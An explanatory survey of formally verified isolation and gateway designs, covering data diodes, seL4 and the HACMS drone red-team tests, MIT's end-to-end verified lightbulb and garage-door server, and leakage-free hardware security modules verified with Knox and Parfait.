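Designers who use a diode need to show that it physically allows data to flow only one way, and the device can be simple enough to evaluate thoroughly. If they instead build a one-way connection from ordinary network hardware, which can carry data both ways, they also have to verify the hardware and its drivers.

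Without acknowledgements, the sender cannot tell whether the receiver is keeping up. Rushby describes several ways to handle this. One is to let the link drop messages and guarantee only that the receiver reads the latest complete one. This works for a stream of temperatures but not for a stream of temperature changes, where one lost message makes every later total wrong. Another is to run the two sides on a common schedule, with a fixed amount of data in each time slot.

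If the receiver has to acknowledge messages, it needs a return channel, and an untrusted receiver could use that channel to send secrets out. Rushby therefore adds a trusted monitor that matches acknowledgements against the messages that went in. The Network Pump, a device from the US Naval Research Laboratory, can combine such a monitor with the data diode. The designers then have to prove a limit on what passes through the return channel, for example at most one acknowledgement of fixed form for each incoming message. The receiver could still signal by delaying its acknowledgements unless the monitor also controls their timing.

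### Verified message filters

When real messages have to leave, the gateway needs to inspect them. *Security Filters for IoT Domain Isolation*, by Bolignano and Plateau, proposes a filter for connected cars and industrial equipment. The filter runs on a verified kernel that their company, Prove & Run, sells, so the paper is partly an advertisement, but it states the theorems explicitly.

An ordinary firewall depends on its operating system and network software, both of which are large and tend to have bugs. In the proposed design, one copy of the network software ends the connection on one side of the filter, and a second copy starts a new connection on the other side. The two copies run in separate compartments, and the kernel forces every message between them through the filter, so the network software doesn't need to be verified. According to Bolignano and Plateau, even a severe fault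 in that software can only interrupt the service.

The filter receives high-level commands instead of packets. Suppose the only permitted commands are "set on" and "set off". A tool generates a parser from a grammar of the permitted commands, together with proofs of two theorems:

- Correctness: for every input, if the parser accepts the input, the input conforms to the grammar.
- Completeness: for every input, if the parser rejects the input, the input does not conform to the grammar.

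Containment depends only on the filter's correctness, while its completeness keeps it useful. A second component, the validator, can enforce rules that are hard to express in a grammar, such as a ban on combining two particular options. These rules may also depend on earlier messages, such as requiring a user to log in before changing a setting.

The filter can then either forward the original bytes or generate new ones from the parsed command. If it forwards the original bytes, the sender can vary any detail that doesn't change the parsed command. For example, if the grammar allowed between 1 and 16 spaces in "set on", the number of spaces could carry 4 bits. Generating new bytes removes this channel because the spacing is always the same.

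This kind of filter works only if someone can list all the permitted commands and their arguments. Some permitted commands may still be dangerous. For example, most embedded devices need a command that installs new firmware, so Bolignano and Plateau add a check on who sent it.

### Verified kernels

The filter depends on a kernel to keep it intact and to block every way around it. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes as a foundation for this kind of system. A program running on seL4 can use a region of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a reference to an object with a set of access rights.

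The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and a proof in Isabelle shows that this code refines its specification. Further theorems limit what programs running on the kernel can do to each other. Authority confinement means that no component gains more authority than the policy predicts. Integrity means that a component cannot modify data unless the policy permits it. Noninterference means that a component learns nothing about another without permission, even through the kernel's internal data, though the theorem does not cover timing. These theorems hold whatever the programs do, so they supply the "for every *u*" in the mediation statement, subject to assumptions about the hardware and other matters outside the kernel's proof.

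They also assume a suitable configuration. A system with a handful of components can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open a path around the gateway. A tool called CAmkES therefore generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the capabilities connect the same components as the description does. When the machine starts, another program creates all the objects. Klein and colleagues had proved a precise model of that program correct but had not yet proved its code correct.

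seL4 can establish mediation but not filtering, which still needs a verified component in one of the compartments. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) lists untampered filtering code among the things that seL4 makes possible. DARPA is the US military's advanced research agency, and it has tested such an arrangement on a helicopter.

### The helicopter test

The test was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme and used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight computer controls the aircraft, and its mission computer communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as a camera. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that a professional red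 team compromised the helicopter within an hour. According to Klein and colleagues, the attackers could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first ran the old software in a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. They then split the software into compartments with narrow connections and rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine.

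Much of the resulting software had no proof of correctness. Ivory prevents a program from corrupting memory but does not ensure that it computes the right thing, and the network code was ordinary C. The architecture made up for some of this. On a smaller quadcopter with a similar layout, only the encryption component could pass messages to the software that communicated with the flight computer, and it was supposed to forward only authenticated commands. Faulty radio software could corrupt a packet but could not forge an authenticated command.

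The red team had six weeks, the source code, all the documentation and root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition on board. The attackers could run any code they liked there, which comes close to testing an arbitrary *u*. *The HACMS program*, an overview of the project, reports that they could not break out of the partition or disrupt the vehicles' operation. When they attacked the quadcopter from inside during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working.

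In February 2017, two software attacks on the helicopter failed during an autonomous mission near Mesa, Arizona, flown with a safety pilot on board. One was a virus from a compromised USB device, meant to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The other was malicious code in the camera software, meant to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a demonstration at the hacker conference DEF CON of an attack that the separation prevented. Attackers who got into the camera of a quadcopter with conventional software overwrote its encryption keys and flew it to their own base. In the HACMS version, only the encryption component could access the keys.

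DARPA writes that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. But the red team's own report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes both an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack and vulnerabilities that remained at the end. An aircraft flew outside its geofence, the area where it was allowed to fly, because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. The attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its software poorly modelled how fast it could slow down. Communications weaknesses also remained, many of which the programme had declared out of scope. Isolation was never meant to prevent these problems, and according to Cofer and colleagues, the red team found no failure of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

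One problem is a harmful message in the correct format. The HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter rejects malformed and unauthenticated messages, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this protects only against malformed ones.

A more basic limitation of the test as evidence about confinement is that the red team was trying to reach the flight controls, not to send secrets out. The quadcopter's untrusted partition had its own WiFi link, so it could transmit without going through any verified component. To confine that software, the designers would have had to remove its direct access to the radio and put a gateway between them. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since tested an arrangement closer to this in a simulated surveillance mission that used real hardware. It ran unmodified multi-drone coordination software in a virtual machine on seL4, with control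 over all of the software's inputs and outputs.

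## How is a proof carried from network packets down to the processor?

A verified gateway is itself a computer with several layers. An application decides which messages to forward, a driver exchanges them with the network card, a compiler translates both programs into machine code, and a processor executes that code. In the HACMS vehicles, some of these layers had no proof of correctness. Two small systems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a lightbulb switched over a network and a server that controls a garage door, show how one theorem can cover most or all of the layers.

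### Why verified parts can fail together

Suppose one team proves a gateway's application correct and another proves its driver correct. The application hands the driver a 74-byte Ethernet frame, including a 14-byte header, and gives the length as 74. In the driver's specification, the length excludes the header, so the driver adds 14 and transmits 88 bytes. The last 14 are whatever followed the frame in memory, so the gateway has a leak much like Heartbleed even though both proofs are correct.

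Erbsen and colleagues built the lightbulb system to rule out bugs of this kind, which arise when the developers of adjacent layers make subtly different assumptions. The remedy is to prove both layers against the same formal description of their interface. In the example, the driver's theorem would begin "if *n* is the length of the data after the header", and the application's proof would have to show that this holds for *n* = 74, which is impossible because the data is only 60 bytes long.

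Erbsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, turns this into a general method. In integration verification, developers specify an interface in a proof assistant, prove that the code using it and the code implementing it are both correct, and then combine the proofs into a theorem about the whole system that doesn't mention the interface. The method also helps developers specify what it means for a single component to be correct, which Erbsen considers exceedingly difficult. The proof of the code that uses the interface fails if the specification guarantees too little, and the proof of the code that implements it fails if the specification guarantees too much.

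### The lightbulb, layer by layer

*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a lightbulb controller that receives commands through an Ethernet card and operates a power relay. The group first built the whole device from conventional parts, with C code running on a commercial microcontroller. They then replaced the software and the hardware separately with versions written in Coq, and checked that each worked with the conventional version of the other. The verified processor runs on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits.

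The application and the driver are written in bedrock2, a small C-like language designed for verification. Its only data type is the machine word. According to its documentation, the language has no recursion because its developers always want to prove that a program cannot run out of stack space. It also has no function pointers, so the compiler can work out the deepest possible chain of calls in advance.

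Proofs about bedrock2 programs use separation logic, a way of reasoning about memory one region at a time. For a function that swaps the contents of two memory locations, the specification looks roughly like this:

{*p* ↦ *a* ∗ *q* ↦ *b* ∗ *R*} swap(*p*, *q*) {*p* ↦ *b* ∗ *q* ↦ *a* ∗ *R*}

The left side describes memory before the call and the right side describes it afterwards. *p* ↦ *a* means address *p* holds the value *a*, and the star means the regions don't overlap. *R* stands for the rest of memory and is the same on both sides, so the function has to leave it unchanged. A tool called a verification condition generator turns a program and its specification into logical statements for someone to prove.

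Specifications can also restrict input and output. The processor communicates with devices through memory-mapped I/O, in which loads and stores at certain addresses reach a device instead of memory. The trace is the list of these loads and stores, with their addresses and values. If a function is only meant to compute something, its specification can require that it leave the trace unchanged, which rules out secret transmission by that function. The driver's proof relates loads and stores to packets, and the application's proof relates packets to the relay.

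The next layer is the compiler, which translates bedrock2 into instructions for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Its current version has five phases, which would treat the statement *x* = (*a* + *b*) × *c* as follows:

1. Flattening splits it into *t* = *a* + *b* and *x* = *t* × *c*.
2. Register allocation replaces the variable names with numbers.
3. Spilling moves variables to memory if the processor has too few registers for them.
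4. Translation produces RISC-V instructions, such as "add x5, x6, x7" for the addition.
5. Encoding turns each instruction into bytes. The addition becomes B3 02 73 00 in hexadecimal.

By the compiler's correctness theorem, if every execution of the source program satisfies a condition, then every execution of the compiled program does too. The condition can concern both memory and the trace. The theorem applies to every program the compiler accepts, so the group had to prove it only once.

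That version of the theorem covers programs that finish, but a controller is supposed to run forever. Bedrock2 therefore allows one infinite loop, at the top level, which calls a function that handles one round of work. A second theorem covers this loop using an invariant, a condition that is true at startup, remains true after every machine step, and implies that the trace so far is good.

The invariant has to hold after every instruction, including in the middle of a round, when the machine's state may not match any state of the source program. The group therefore defined it to mean that the machine is a finite number of steps away from a state that matches the end of a round. No single number would work for every case, because the machine might need a few dozen more instructions when no packet is waiting and thousands when it has one to process.

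The last layer is the processor, which comes from Kami, a framework for verified hardware. It has a four-stage pipeline, so it works on several instructions at once, whereas the RISC-V specification describes a machine that finishes each instruction before starting the next. If one instruction writes to register x5 and the next reads it, a badly designed pipeline could read the old value. The proof has to rule this out for every program. Kami and the compiler also used different descriptions of RISC-V, the first written from the hardware side and the second from the software side. A separate part of the project proves that they agree.

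### How the interfaces drop out

Let *A* be the source code of the application and driver, and comp(*A*) the bytes the compiler produces from it. Let Good be the set of permitted traces. Three other sets describe what can happen at each level: Src(*A*) contains the traces that *A* can produce according to the definition of bedrock2, ISA(*m*) contains those of an ideal RISC-V machine running the bytes *m*, and Chip(*m*) contains those of the pipelined processor. In simplified form, and leaving out the translations between levels, the group proved three theorems:

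- Program: Src(*A*) ⊆ Good.
- Compiler: for every program *c* and every set of traces *S*, if Src(*c*) ⊆ *S*, then ISA(comp(*c*)) ⊆ *S*.
- Processor: for every *m*, Chip(*m*) ⊆ ISA(*m*).

The compiler theorem has an assumption, Src(*c*) ⊆ *S*, and the program theorem supplies it if *c* is *A* and *S* is Good. The result is ISA(comp(*A*)) ⊆ Good. Combining this with the processor theorem gives the final statement:

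Chip(comp(*A*)) ⊆ Good

Src and ISA no longer appear in the theorem. To understand what it guarantees, a reader needs to know the processor design, the bytes in its memory and which traces are good, but not how bedrock2 or even RISC-V works.

This also makes mistakes in the internal specifications harmless. Gruetter's 2025 thesis from the same group, *Techniques for Foundational End-to-End Verification of Systems Stacks*, describes the interface between software and hardware as cancelling out. Suppose the description of RISC-V wrongly defined "add" as subtraction. The compiler's proof would fail, because the compiled program would no longer add. If someone then changed the compiler to match the wrong description, the processor's proof would fail unless the processor also subtracted, in which case the lightbulb would still work. The error would matter only if someone moved the program to a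 different chip.

MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Software* slightly overstates the theorem's scope when it says it covers "everything digital" in a simple embedded system, because the group did not verify the Ethernet card. The proof also stops at the processor's design in Coq. To get a working chip, the group exports that design to the hardware language Bluespec, converts it to Verilog, another hardware language, and uses FPGA tools to configure the circuits. The theorem assumes that these steps preserve the design.

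### Omnisemantics

The source program doesn't determine everything that happens when it runs. For example, the network card may return any value, and a buffer's location in memory depends on the compiler. Behaviour is unspecified if the language definition permits several outcomes, and undefined if it gives none, as when a program writes past the end of an array. A proof has to cover all the permitted outcomes and show that the program never does anything undefined.

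Suppose a driver reads a 16-bit length *n* from the card and copies *n* bytes into a buffer with room for 1,520. A traditional language definition describes one execution at a time, using statements of the form *t*/*s* ⇓ *v*/*s*′, which mean that program *t*, started in state *s*, may finish with value *v* in state *s*′. One can derive such a statement for the driver with *n* = 60, but this proves only that the driver can work. With *n* = 65,535, the driver writes past the end of the buffer. No statement describes that execution, and the derivation for *n* = 60 doesn't show the problem.

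Omnisemantics replaces the single outcome with a set *Q*. The statement *t*/*s* ⇓ *Q* means that every possible execution of *t* from *s* finishes with a result in *Q*. To derive it for the driver, one has to satisfy a rule like this:

If rest(*n*)/*s* ⇓ *Q* for every *n* from 0 to 65,535, then (read *n*; rest(*n*))/*s* ⇓ *Q*.

Here rest(*n*) is what the driver does after reading *n*. Because the value read is unspecified, the rule requires a derivation for every *n*, including 65,535. That case has no derivation, because writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behaviour and no rule covers it. The proof therefore fails for every choice of *Q* until the programmer adds a check that *n* is at most 1,520.

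*Omnisemantics* (Charguéraud, Chlipala and colleagues, 2023) reports that three groups had worked with this idea before anyone described it in full. One was the lightbulb group, which called it CPS semantics. *Q* may contain results that never occur, just as a protocol specification may permit traces that a particular system never produces.

The technique is especially useful for compilers. Forward simulation, the obvious way to prove a compiler correct, shows that the compiled program can match each step of the source program. This is not enough for containment if the compiled program can behave differently from run to run. A compiled program that could always match the source program would pass even if it transmitted the contents of memory on some runs.

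Backward simulation closes this gap by matching each step of the compiled program to steps of the source program. But one source step often becomes many instructions, and the proof must then cover every half-finished state in between. CompCert, a verified C compiler, mostly avoids this problem by making its intermediate languages deterministic. For example, it assigns pointers in a fixed way, but this complicates the proof whenever the compiler reorders memory allocations.

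With omnisemantics, the compiler's theorem can start from the assumption that all executions of the source program end in *Q*. The proof can then follow the source program, as in forward simulation, and still conclude that all executions of the compiled program end in states that correspond to *Q*. For example, when the compiler has to place a buffer, the assumption already covers every address it might choose. Charguéraud and colleagues prove this for programs that terminate and leave programs that crash or run forever to future work. The lightbulb's loop needed its own invariant because it never terminates.

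### The garage-door server

The lightbulb accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) describe a garage-door server that changes its single bit of state only in response to authenticated messages. They believe theirs is the first proof of a full software stack that models both network input and network output, and the output is the more important of the two for containment.

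The server uses elliptic-curve cryptography to authenticate messages. An elliptic curve is a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, usually with arithmetic modulo a large prime, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The owner of the garage picks a secret number *k* and calculates the public key *K* = *kB*, which is a fixed point *B* added to itself *k* times. Recovering *k* from *K* is supposed to be impractical, even though calculating *K* from *k* is quick. This lets the server check that a message comes from someone who knows *k*, even though the server doesn't have *k*.

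A simplified version of the specification divides the server's trace into rounds, in each of which it handles at most one packet *p*. Let *b* be the bit at the start of the round and *b*′ the bit at the end, and let valid(*K*, *p*) mean that *p* passes the authentication check as the mathematics of the curve defines it. Then:

*b*′ = 1 − *b* if valid(*K*, *p*), and *b*′ = *b* otherwise

The specification also determines which packets the server may send. If Good is the set of traces that follow these rules, the theorem is roughly that a RISC-V machine with the server's machine code loaded into its memory will, whatever packets arrive and however long it has been running, eventually reach a point at which its whole trace so far is in Good.

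Erbsen's thesis describes this as "always eventually" satisfying a condition on traces. The theorem rules out forbidden packets even between the points where the condition holds, because a forbidden packet would remain in every later trace and keep all of them out of Good. It also guarantees that the server never gets stuck.

The distance between the mathematics and the machine code is much greater than it was for the lightbulb. A coordinate of a point on the curve is typically about 256 bits long. On a 32-bit processor it takes up eight words, so multiplying two coordinates by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of words, plus additions and carries. The group used different techniques for different parts of this distance:

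- Computer algebra handles equations such as those for adding points.
- For some libraries, the group wrote functional programs, which resemble mathematical definitions, and reasoned about them by replacing expressions with equal ones. Verified compilers translate functional and C-like programs into lower-level code.
- For C-like code, the group used separation logic, verification conditions and symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of unknown values. They even proved some parts directly as machine code.

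All of these proofs share definitions in Coq, whose kernel checks the combined result. The theorem's statement refers to no programming language except machine language. A reader can check that statement without understanding or trusting any of the tools, compilers or internal interfaces.

This leaves much less to trust than earlier work on the same kind of cryptographic code did. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* describes Fiat Cryptography, which generates verified arithmetic code that web browsers were already using in about half of their secure connections. Anyone who relied on that code also had to trust the program that printed it as C and the tools that compiled the C. On the software side, the garage-door server requires trust only in Coq's kernel, the formal description of RISC-V and the specification.

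The server's proof stops at machine code, one layer above where the lightbulb's proof ends, so it assumes that the processor follows the RISC-V specification. A processor theorem of the form Chip(*m*) ⊆ ISA(*m*) could partly replace this assumption. It would extend the ban on forbidden packets to the processor, but not the guarantee that the server keeps working, because a processor that froze would also satisfy the theorem.

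The group's productivity varied widely between combinations of tools and tasks, and it does not recommend every method it tried. Gruetter adds that getting one small kernel to check all the reasoning takes considerable effort. For example, to verify a loop that copies a packet, the programmer normally has to write an invariant describing the program's state on every pass, although most of that state is the same as before the loop. Gruetter's method, Live Verification, displays what is known about the program's state as the programmer writes the code. The programmer then only has to enter how the invariant differs from the state just before the loop.

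### Later systems

Gruetter's thesis also extends the toolchain to a trap handler, a routine that runs when the processor encounters an instruction it doesn't support. A processor without a multiplication circuit can use the handler to multiply in software. The proof combines results about C-like functions, the compiler and hand-written assembly code to show that programs behave as if the hardware supported the missing instruction.

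Parts of the toolchain have reached widely used software. BoringSSL's *bedrock2 platform, tests, 64-bit p256_coord_sub* prepares Google's cryptographic library for more code proved with bedrock2 and Fiat Cryptography, starting with a function that subtracts coordinates on a common elliptic curve. This is much less than an end-to-end theorem, because a proof of one function doesn't cover the rest of the program that calls it.

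*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) uses a different framework for a far larger end-to-end proof. It covers xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Unlike the two MIT devices, xv6 runs on several processor cores at once. Developing the framework and verifying xv6 with AI agents took 102 days. Proofs about whole kernel functions run to 445,970 lines, or about 67 for every line of code, and proofs about user programs add another 135,960. An agent later ported the framework and its proofs from Rocq to Lean.

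The project found eleven bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of RISC-V. A mistake in the description of RISC-V would not have affected the final result for the lightbulb, but the xv6 proof relies on the model to describe the hardware. Any remaining mistake in the model could therefore make the theorem false for a real processor, even though it holds for the model.

One of the xv6 theorems is close to a containment result. It specifies what may appear on the console when a user types any sequence of certain commands, even if some of them run unverified programs in a sandbox and the machine loses power any number of times. Its full statement has 630 definitions over 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of the kernel's code. That is a lot to read to learn exactly what the theorem guarantees, but it is far shorter than the proof.

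### What the theorems leave out

The lightbulb's trace records what passes between the processor and the Ethernet card, not what appears on the cable. Even if a verified driver sends the card a correct 30-byte message, a faulty card could pad it with 16 bytes from an earlier frame.

The garage-door theorem shows that the server performs the right calculation, but not that forging a message is hard. For HMAC, which is a different authentication method, Beringer, Petcher and colleagues proved in Coq both that an OpenSSL implementation follows the official standard and that the standard has the expected cryptographic properties. They also connected these results to a proof of the compiler. Their theorem covers the cryptographic function but not network drivers or a processor.

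Neither MIT device runs an untrusted program. A similar device could act as a gateway for an untrusted program running on a separate computer wired to it, because the theorems hold for every possible input. The designers would have to write and verify a new application and a driver for the second connection, but they could keep the compiler and its proof. Complete mediation would require that the untrusted computer have no other wired or radio link to the outside.

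The most important omission for containment is timing. The traces record the order and contents of loads and stores but not the number of clock cycles between them, so, as with the SCION router, delays that depend on a secret would not violate the theorems. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) addresses such delays with another end-to-end theorem in Coq.

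## How can a proof rule out leaks through timing and malformed commands?

An attacker who can send a device any bytes and time its replies to the clock cycle may learn secrets that none of the replies contain. The lightbulb and garage-door theorems don't rule this out because their traces leave out time. There are two main ways to rule it out. One is to compare the signals on a device's wires directly with a short specification of the device's purpose. The other is to list which parts of a computation may affect timing, then prove separately that the software keeps secrets out of those parts and that nothing else affects the hardware's timing.

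### A device that guards a PIN

A hardware security module is a small, single-purpose computer that keeps secrets for a host computer. Certificate authorities store signing keys in these modules, and cloud providers use them to protect backups. Attackers who take over the host can send the module any command but can't read its memory.

Athalye (2024), in *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, describes a module that stores a backup key behind a four-digit PIN. Its specification has two operations:

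- store(*secret*, *PIN*) saves both values and sets a counter of failed attempts to zero.
- retrieve(*guess*) returns an error if the counter has reached ten. Otherwise it compares the guess with the PIN. If they match, it resets the counter and returns the secret. If not, it adds one to the counter and returns the same error.

There are 10,000 possible PINs, so ten guesses have a 0.1% chance of including the right one. But suppose the programmer compares the guess with the PIN using the C function strcmp, which stops at the first mismatch. If the PIN is 1337, the module takes slightly longer to reject 1234 than 0000, because the first digit of 1234 is right. An attacker who measures the delay can work out the digits one at a time, which raises the chance of success within ten guesses to about 7%. Every reply still matches the specification, so a refinement proof that ignores time would succeed.

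Such a module could leak in many other ways. It could return different error codes for a wrong PIN and for too many attempts, or fill the unused bytes of a reply with leftover memory. It could reply before saving the updated counter, so that an attacker who cut the power before the save would get another guess. Even if the programmer avoids branches that depend on the PIN, the compiler may introduce one, and some processors take longer to multiply certain numbers. These leaks arise in different layers, but an attacker on the host observes all of them through the same wires.

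### The real world and the ideal world

Information-preserving refinement defines security at those wires. It models both the specification and the device as state machines. One step of the specification is a whole operation, such as retrieve(1234). The device's state is the contents of every register and memory in its circuit, and each step of the device sets the input wires, reads the output wires or runs the circuit for one clock cycle.

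The definition compares two worlds. The real world contains the device and a driver, a program that translates operations into signals. For retrieve(1234), the driver encodes the command as bytes, sends them over the wires, waits for the reply and decodes it. An observer can call operations through the driver or bypass it and put any signals on the wires, and can switch between the two at any time. Switching to the wires represents an attack on the host, and switching back represents moving the device to a clean machine.

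In the ideal world, the specification replaces the device, and operations go straight to it. When the observer uses the wires, a program called the emulator receives the observer's input signals and produces the output signals. The emulator has no access to the specification's internal state and can only call its operations.

Let *D* be the device, *S* the specification and *d* the driver. *D* is an information-preserving refinement of *S* if:

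There exists an emulator *e* such that Real(*D*, *d*) ≈ Ideal(*S*, *e*).

The symbol ≈ means that the two worlds give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, however the observer mixes operations and signals. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers use similar definitions to show that a protocol reveals nothing beyond its intended result. Those definitions often require only that no feasible computation can tell the two worlds apart, whereas this one requires identical outputs.

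The emulator's existence proves that nothing extra leaks, because attackers could run it themselves. It needs only their own input signals and the results of operations they are allowed to call, so they could learn anything the device's wires reveal by calling those operations instead. The emulator can't gain an advantage by making extra guesses at the PIN, because each wrong guess would increase the specification's counter. An observer who switched back to the operations would then run out of attempts sooner in the ideal world than in the real one.

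No emulator can imitate the module that uses strcmp. The specification returns the same error to the emulator for the guesses 1234 and 0000, so the emulator can't determine which reply the real module would delay. If the module always takes the same number of cycles to reject a guess, the emulator can wait that long and send the error.

Information-preserving refinement differs from noninterference, which would forbid a signing module's output from depending on its secret key. Information-preserving refinement allows a signature because the specification does. It would also allow the device to output the key if the specification had an operation that returned it.

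### One answer to every malformed command

A specification that lists only valid operations doesn't define how a device should respond to bytes that encode none of them. An attacker can send such bytes even though a well-behaved driver never does, so the emulator has to reproduce the device's response without access to the device's secrets.

Parfait, a framework for proving information-preserving refinement, turns this into a rule for the function that handles commands. Let decode(*b*) be the command that the bytes *b* represent, or "none" if they don't represent one. The function must satisfy two conditions:

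- If decode(*b*) is a command, the device's new state and its reply must be the encoded forms of the new state and reply that the specification gives for that command.
- If decode(*b*) is "none", the state must stay the same and the reply must be one fixed error message.

Suppose a signing module accepts only commands whose first byte is 1 ("initialize") or 2 ("sign"). If the first byte is 3, the module must send the fixed error message, regardless of the rest of the command or the key it holds. A module that attached leftover memory to its error message, a leak similar to Heartbleed, would violate the second condition. So would a module that sent a different message when it had no key yet.

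A fixed message is stricter than information-preserving refinement requires, because the sender cannot vary it. The definition would allow a device to send malformed bytes back, since the emulator receives those bytes.

Valid commands can also fail in rare cases because the signing calculation has no usable result, for example when one of the two numbers that make up the signature is zero. The specification gives the same "no signature" reply whatever the reason, so the real module must not reveal which check failed, even through its timing. The code therefore always calculates a signature, then combines every byte with a mask that keeps the signature if all the checks passed and replaces it with zeros if any failed.

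### From Knox to Parfait

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, the first framework for such proofs, and used it to verify three devices. One of them generated one-time passwords, and its specification was only ten lines long, not counting the definition of the password algorithm. Knox compared each specification directly with the whole circuit, including its software. It did this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether certain logical formulas can be true.

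This didn't work for public-key cryptography. The specification of a signature is a short piece of mathematics, while the device runs heavily optimized code on a pipelined processor, and the solver couldn't relate the two in one step. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, therefore built Parfait, which divides the proof among five levels:

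1. The specification, written in F*, a language for programs and proofs about them.
2. An implementation in Low*, a C-like language within F*.
3. The C code that a compiler called KaRaMeL generates from it.
4. The assembly code that CompCert generates from the C code.
5. The complete circuit, with its processor, memories and stored software.

The first four levels treat a whole command as one step. Only the circuit has clock cycles.

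Developers can prove refinement separately for each pair of neighbouring levels because information-preserving refinement is transitive. If the circuit refines the assembly code and the assembly code refines the specification, then the circuit refines the specification. This holds because the emulators combine. The circuit's emulator issues assembly-level commands, and the assembly code's emulator can carry out those commands while calling only the specification. Running the first on top of the second gives an emulator that imitates the circuit and calls only the specification. The drivers combine in a similar way.

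Each step can therefore use a different method. The two conditions on commands connect the first two levels, and developers could reuse proofs from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. The next two steps rely on the correctness of the compilers. None of these steps involves timing, so a program that used strcmp would pass them all, but the proof for the circuit would fail. It would also fail if the compiler had introduced the timing leak. Parfait can therefore use the standard version of CompCert, even though it isn't guaranteed to preserve secret-independent timing.

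### Keeping the assembly code and the circuit in step

The emulator for the circuit runs a copy of the circuit, with the same software but dummy data in place of the secrets. The copy receives the same input signals as the real device. When the copy is about to save its new state, the emulator reads the command from the copy's memory and passes it to the level above. The emulator then puts the reply into the copy's memory, and the copy transmits it. If a secret affected the real device's timing, the copy's timing would differ because it contains different data.

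The proof must also show that the circuit computes the same result as the assembly code. Knox2, Parfait's tool for this step, runs both with symbols in place of unknown values. Computing a signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles, and by the end the formulas for the two results are too complicated for a solver to compare.

Knox2 therefore compares them along the way. Suppose a register in the assembly program holds (*a* + *b*) × *c*, while the matching register in the circuit holds *c* × (*b* + *a*). The solver proves that the two are equal, and Knox2 replaces both with a new symbol, *v*. The next calculation starts from *v*, so the formulas stay short. If the solver can't prove a pair equal, Knox2 keeps the longer formulas and tries again later.

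These comparisons happen at points such as branches, arithmetic instructions and the start and end of functions. A developer supplies about ten lines that match registers and memory addresses in the assembly program with those in the circuit. Nobody has to trust those lines, because Knox2 replaces values only after the solver has proved them equal.

### Four verified modules

Athalye and colleagues verified two applications on two processors. One signs certificates. The other combines passwords with a secret key before hashing them, so an attacker who steals the resulting database can't test guesses without the module.

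| Application and processor | Specification (lines) | Software (lines) | Hardware (lines) | Circuit proof, running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer, Ibex | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |
| Signer, PicoRV32 | 40 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Password hasher, Ibex | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Password hasher, PicoRV32 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 minutes |

The hardware is written in Verilog. Ibex comes from OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, and its designers did not build it for verification. The group made two changes to it, removing a type of reset that Knox didn't support and simplifying the multiplier.

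The signer's software needed about 500 lines of proof. With the framework in place, the group wrote and verified the password hasher in two hours. Moving the applications from Ibex to PicoRV32 took another two hours of a developer's time and ten lines of new proof. The proof for PicoRV32 took longer to run because the processor, though simpler, needs more cycles to create a signature.

For the signer on Ibex, Knox2 checks about 300 cycles per second, while the real chip runs at 100 million. To find timing bugs sooner, developers can shorten a loop, for example from 80 passes to 2. This makes the program's result wrong but usually preserves any timing leak, and they restore the full loop for the final proof. Developers must run Knox2 again after any later change to the software or the circuit, because the theorem covers only that specific program on that specific chip.

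The verified signer produces 1.1 signatures per second on Ibex, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial modules that use different hardware. Most of the difference seems to come from CompCert, since the same software produces 8.1 signatures per second when compiled with GCC, a widely used unverified compiler.

Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the specification, about 100 lines of driver code and several proof tools. The theorems about information-preserving refinement are in Coq, the software proofs are in F* and the circuit proofs use Rosette. Arguments on paper connect the three. For example, Parfait assumes that KaRaMeL and CompCert give the C code the same meaning, and KaRaMeL's correctness proof is partial and also on paper. The single Coq proof for the lightbulb was designed to avoid such gaps between adjacent layers.

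The method has so far worked only for simple processors. Athalye and colleagues expect that fast Intel and AMD processors, which execute instructions out of order, would need new techniques. The observer in their model sees every digital signal at every cycle, but not power use or electromagnetic radiation. Specifications also can't contain random choices. The signer doesn't need them because it derives the one-time number in each signature from a secret key and a counter.

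### Constant-time programs

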